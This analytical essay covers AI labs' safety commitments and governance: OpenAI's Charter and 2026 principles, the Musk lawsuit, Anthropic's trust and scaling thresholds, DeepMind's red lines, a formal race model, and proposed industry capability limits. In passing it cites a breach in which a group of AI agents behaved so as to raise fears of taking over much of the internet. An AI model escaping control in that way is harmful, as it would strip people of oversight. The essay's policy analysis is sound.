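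Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their argument. The full evidence for normalization appears only after a disaster, so they can't prove that it's happening now. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but it's often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just normal. AI researchers also discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness isn't enough if the pressures remain, but concede that this is hard to verify. Finally, they treat companies and governments as if they worked in much the same way.

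Without waiting for a disaster, researchers could look for evidence of whether the labs are learning or drifting by comparing successive versions of their safety policies to see what changed and when. The rules should change in response to new information about safety if the labs are learning, and loosen after moves by competitors if they are drifting.

By this test, OpenAI's record is mixed. The April 2025 clause looks like drift because it tied OpenAI's safeguards to what rivals do. The stricter rules of August to November 2026 look like learning, since they followed a breach, a near miss and new evidence about Astra. But these are only a few revisions by one company, and the stricter ones came just after a very public failure. It would be more informative to see whether OpenAI keeps them when a rival has pulled ahead and nothing has gone wrong for a year.

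## Do stated missions restrain the labs?

A mission restrains a lab only if somebody can enforce it against the lab's leaders, and such enforcement has been rare. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within a week. In 2026 a court threw out Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, without deciding whether he was right. A mission can also make a lab hurry, because every lab can argue that the world will be safer if that lab reaches AGI first.

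### OpenAI's Charter and its 2026 principles

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that it might typically act once the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

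That promise is missing from the principles that Altman published in April 2026, although the mission is the same.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A safer rival that is close to AGI | OpenAI will stop competing and help it | Nothing |
| Whom OpenAI serves | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Everyone should benefit, but no fiduciary duty |
| A race between labs | An explicit worry | Nothing |
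| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI will always try to minimize them | Nothing |
| Concentration of power | OpenAI will avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | OpenAI will resist it, and wants democratic processes to settle key decisions |
| Holding back to solve safety problems | Only the promise to help a safer rival | OpenAI expects periods of working with governments and other labs before it proceeds |
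| Changes to the principles | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will explain when, how and why they change |

The periods of collaboration that Altman expects are in one way a weaker commitment than the Charter's promise, because he predicts them without promising them and doesn't say what would trigger them. But they could apply to OpenAI's own work even when no rival is safer or further ahead, whereas the Charter's promise did nothing to slow OpenAI down if it was in the lead. They could also apply to "societal problems" as well as technical ones.

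heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift from long-term safety towards present-day questions of power and prosperity. It suggests that the new language about concentrated power may be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles appeared, but Altman's text doesn't mention it. A reader of both could not tell whether the promise to help a safer rival still held, even though OpenAI had just committed to being open about such changes.

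By late 2026, that promise might have applied. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of his "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, which looks much like the Charter's typical trigger. OpenAI kept competing with Google DeepMind. It could argue that Legg's AGI isn't the Charter's AGI, that Google may not be careful enough to deserve help, or that OpenAI may be at least as close. And if Greg Brockman is right that OpenAI has already built AGI, nobody else can build it first. Any of these defenses might be true, but only OpenAI gets to judge them.

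### Who could enforce OpenAI's mission?

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put somebody else's interests first, as a trustee must for a child who will inherit. If the trustee misspends the money, someone can sue on the child's behalf. Humanity has no such representative, so how far a duty to humanity restrains a lab depends on how the company is set up.

OpenAI used to tell investors in its profit-making arm that the mission and the Charter's principles came before any obligation to make a profit. A nonprofit board controlled that arm. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to news reports at the time, the board also asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft,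 and he was back within five days.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the change with conditions. When the directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model.

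These conditions are more useful than a general duty to humanity because they name a decision and say who can make it. But they are weaker because nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start. The state officials can object to a breach by OpenAI only if they find out about it.

The foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delaying a model, because most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Taylor repeated in March 2026 that the foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and preparing society for AI, and expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Some of this would pay for independent testing of models and for defences against epidemics. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the foundation would lose about $26 billion, more than its whole commitment. Its directors might still order the delay, but the foundation would then have much less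 money for medical research.

Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt to have a court enforce OpenAI's mission. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He argued that Altman and Brockman had "stole[n] a charity" by building a for-profit company that became the main business. If he had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

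After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) noted that the jury "did not rule on the merits". Musk's lawyers announced an appeal.

The time limit for suing was three years, and Musk sued in 2024. According to Daily Journal, he argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he at least didn't know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on profits. OpenAI replied that his donations had stopped in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019. The judge had twice refused to end the case over the time limit before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

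The case shows why suing over a mission is generally difficult. Companies usually drift from their purpose in small steps. A donor who sues at the first step has little to complain about, but one who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline to sue. OpenAI also argued that Musk gave his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. Musk also owned a competing AI company, which made it easy for OpenAI's lawyers to call the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Even if all of this is true, OpenAI could still have betrayed its mission, and no court has yet decided whether it did.

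### Anthropic's shareholders, trust and thresholds

Anthropic wrote its purpose into its legal form from the beginning, and its directors must weigh that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth, whichever is less.

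Anthropic's stock market listing made its mission easier to defend in court. Before the listing, a lawsuit required shareholders with a 2% stake. When trading began on 19 November 2026, the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). At that valuation, a 2% stake is worth $35 billion, which very few people could have put together. Now an investor with $2 million in shares can sue. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could have approved. The listing also brought in many shareholders who may care more about the share price than about humanity's long-term benefit.

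Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trust can protect the company's mission better than a lawsuit can, since directors can act before the harm occurs. But the 2023 arrangement allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without its consent. Like OpenAI's old board, the trustees would also have to worry about what employees might do.

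Anthropic can change its safety thresholds more easily than its structure. In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training stronger models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said Anthropic saw little sense in promising to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. He may well be right, but this means the promise held only until keeping it seemed likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but the people who would have to conclude this have more to lose from it than almost anyone.

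### DeepMind's red lines

DeepMind tried to protect its principles through the terms of its sale. Google bought it in 2014 for some $500 million, after Hassabis had turned down a larger offer from Facebook. He told TIME that he chose Google partly because it had been "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as part of the deal. The company's published red lines ruled out uses such as surveillance and weapons.

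Outsiders could not tell how reliable these promises were. Google had reportedly agreed to an independent ethics board, but when TIME asked whether the board existed, Hassabis answered that it was "all confidential". DeepMind had an internal review committee under its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the company's executives made the final decisions. When asked what would happen if Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted to cross a red line, Ibrahim said, "We haven't had that issue yet."

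DeepMind spent years seeking a firmer safeguard, a separate legal structure that would keep any single company from controlling its AI, but Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles the pledge not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology. Hassabis was one of the two executives who announced the change, so it can't be explained simply as a parent company overruling a lab. Whoever wanted the change, promises Google made when it bought DeepMind are a weak restraint if Google can withdraw them.

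### Why every careful lab wants to lead

In its Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a fuller version, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A careful company at the frontier develops safety methods that others can copy. Its good practices attract staff and customers, so competitors have to match them. Amodei tells new Anthropic hires to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

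This argument has some merit. A lab can't study how the most capable models misbehave without access to them, and governments listen to the companies that build them. But Amodei admits to "a real tension", because the strategy works better for the leading company and "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

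Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, builds on that footnote to argue that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to race for first. He says that by racing, Anthropic leads others to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

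Whether a careful lab reduces the overall risk depends on how much it speeds up everyone else. Nobody knows the real risks, but as an illustration, suppose the leading lab has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a more careful newcomer would have a 4 percent chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the average risk falls to 7 percent. But if the extra competition makes both labs cut their testing, and each risk rises by half to 15 and 6 percent, the average becomes 10.5 percent. That is higher than the 10 percent risk without the newcomer, even though the newcomer is still much safer than its rival.

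Any lab can make the argument, since it only has to believe it is more trustworthy than the others. Many have, and distrust of existing labs has repeatedly led people to found new ones. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI's founders worried about AI under the control of any one person or profit-making company. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, both early backers of DeepMind, helped fund OpenAI. People who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and Musk founded xAI. Each founder could sincerely believe their own lab was the safest, though they can't all have been right.

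Countries can also argue that they must build AI before a rival does. Amodei opposes a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese researcher could feel the same about the United States.

### A simple model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out mathematically how such competition could affect safety. Their model has these parts:

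1. Several teams, n of them, compete to build the first very powerful AI.
2. Each team has a level of skill, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
3. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is c − s.
4. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
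5. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values somebody else's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

The model's equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Those choices depend on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ ÷ (n × e), capped at 1. Safety falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises.

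If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e). A weak team takes more risk to make up for its lack of skill.

If everyone knows everyone's skill, the strongest team chooses s = Δ ÷ e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. If it took more precautions than its lead allows, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

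With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race here becomes more dangerous when there are more teams, and also when the teams know more. The second result surprised the authors. Informed teams do make better decisions, but each decides what is best for itself. When two teams can see that they are almost level, both have a strong reason to take risks.

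Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. If enmity (e) were 0.1 instead of 1, even twenty teams that didn't know anyone's skill, including their own, would take full precautions, because none would much mind losing. This is the model's best argument against describing AI as a contest between good and evil.

The model's percentages aren't forecasts, because it leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its safety level once and never sees a warning, whereas OpenAI changed its rules after the Hugging Face breach. The model has no regulators or agreements, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down, though a more reliable product may sell better. It does show that a race can be dangerous even if every team reasons perfectly and badly wants to avoid a disaster, which makes it harder to dismiss than an argument that relies on executives being reckless.

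DeepMind's decision to publish its Chinchilla research in 2022 partly fits the model. The research showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion, for about the same amount of computing. TIME called the research "a blueprint for a faster engine". If only DeepMind had known this, publishing would have given away some of the lead that gives a careful team time to take precautions. If others knew already, as Hassabis said, the paper still helped everyone who didn't, including people who had not yet joined the race. He told TIME that AI researchers might soon have to stop publishing openly, because some readers, among them "nation states", used the published work without contributing any of their own.

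### Can the labs agree on limits?

A lab that slows down alone may only fall behind. OpenAI said its September 2026 pause came "at a real competitive cost". That autumn, the leaders of several labs began proposing that the labs slow down together.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two things had changed his mind: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face breach showed how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

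1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The labs can't complete even the second step alone. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. The third step is harder still. Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that rules for AI "have to be international", and cited climate change as a discouraging precedent. The United States and Britain had just declined to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris, although it contained no enforceable commitments.

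Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. When the leading company proposes that everyone slow down, it is also proposing to keep its lead. That is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but the rules could still be good. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

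Karpf's worry fits the voluntary "super intelligence" accord that the White House arranged on 29 September much better. President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

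Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. The threshold is met if the company either observes this acceleration or expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended investor filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Acting on a forecast is sensible, because there may be little time left to respond once the acceleration is obvious. But Anthropic is policing itself, since it wrote the threshold, decided when it had been met, and chooses most of what happens next.

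METR provided a limited outside check on Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

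Anthropic's reason is fair, and *Racing to the Precipice* supports it, since rivals who know more about each other may take more risks. But no lab can trust an agreement to slow down unless it can check that the others are keeping to it. Evaluators inside each company could solve this by reporting whether the lab had broken a limit, without revealing how its models work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing three less sensitive figures: how much of the company's AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

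Any shared limit also needs a shared measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the correct word after that 1/8, its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Comparing two labs fairly would require testing their models on the same text.

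On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made this part of a broader proposal, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They could raise a limit as safety methods improved, but only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not propose a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check it or suggest a penalty for breaking it.

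The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a limit that changes can still restrain a company. Drug companies may sell a new medicine only once they have shown that it works, and many medicines never get that far. But somebody other than the company decides whether the evidence is good enough, and Downes is right where no outsider makes that decision.

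Anthropic answered within the week. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures, which labs rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code or solve scientific problems, so two models with the same perplexity could differ enormously in what they can do. Labs could also game the measure, and a limit on the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

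Pachocki had already suggested combining perplexity with other measurements, so he and Kaplan may not disagree much on this. But under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would adopt the common limits for itself and commit not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In 2018, OpenAI made a similar promise to stop competing with a safer project, and left itself to decide when to do so.
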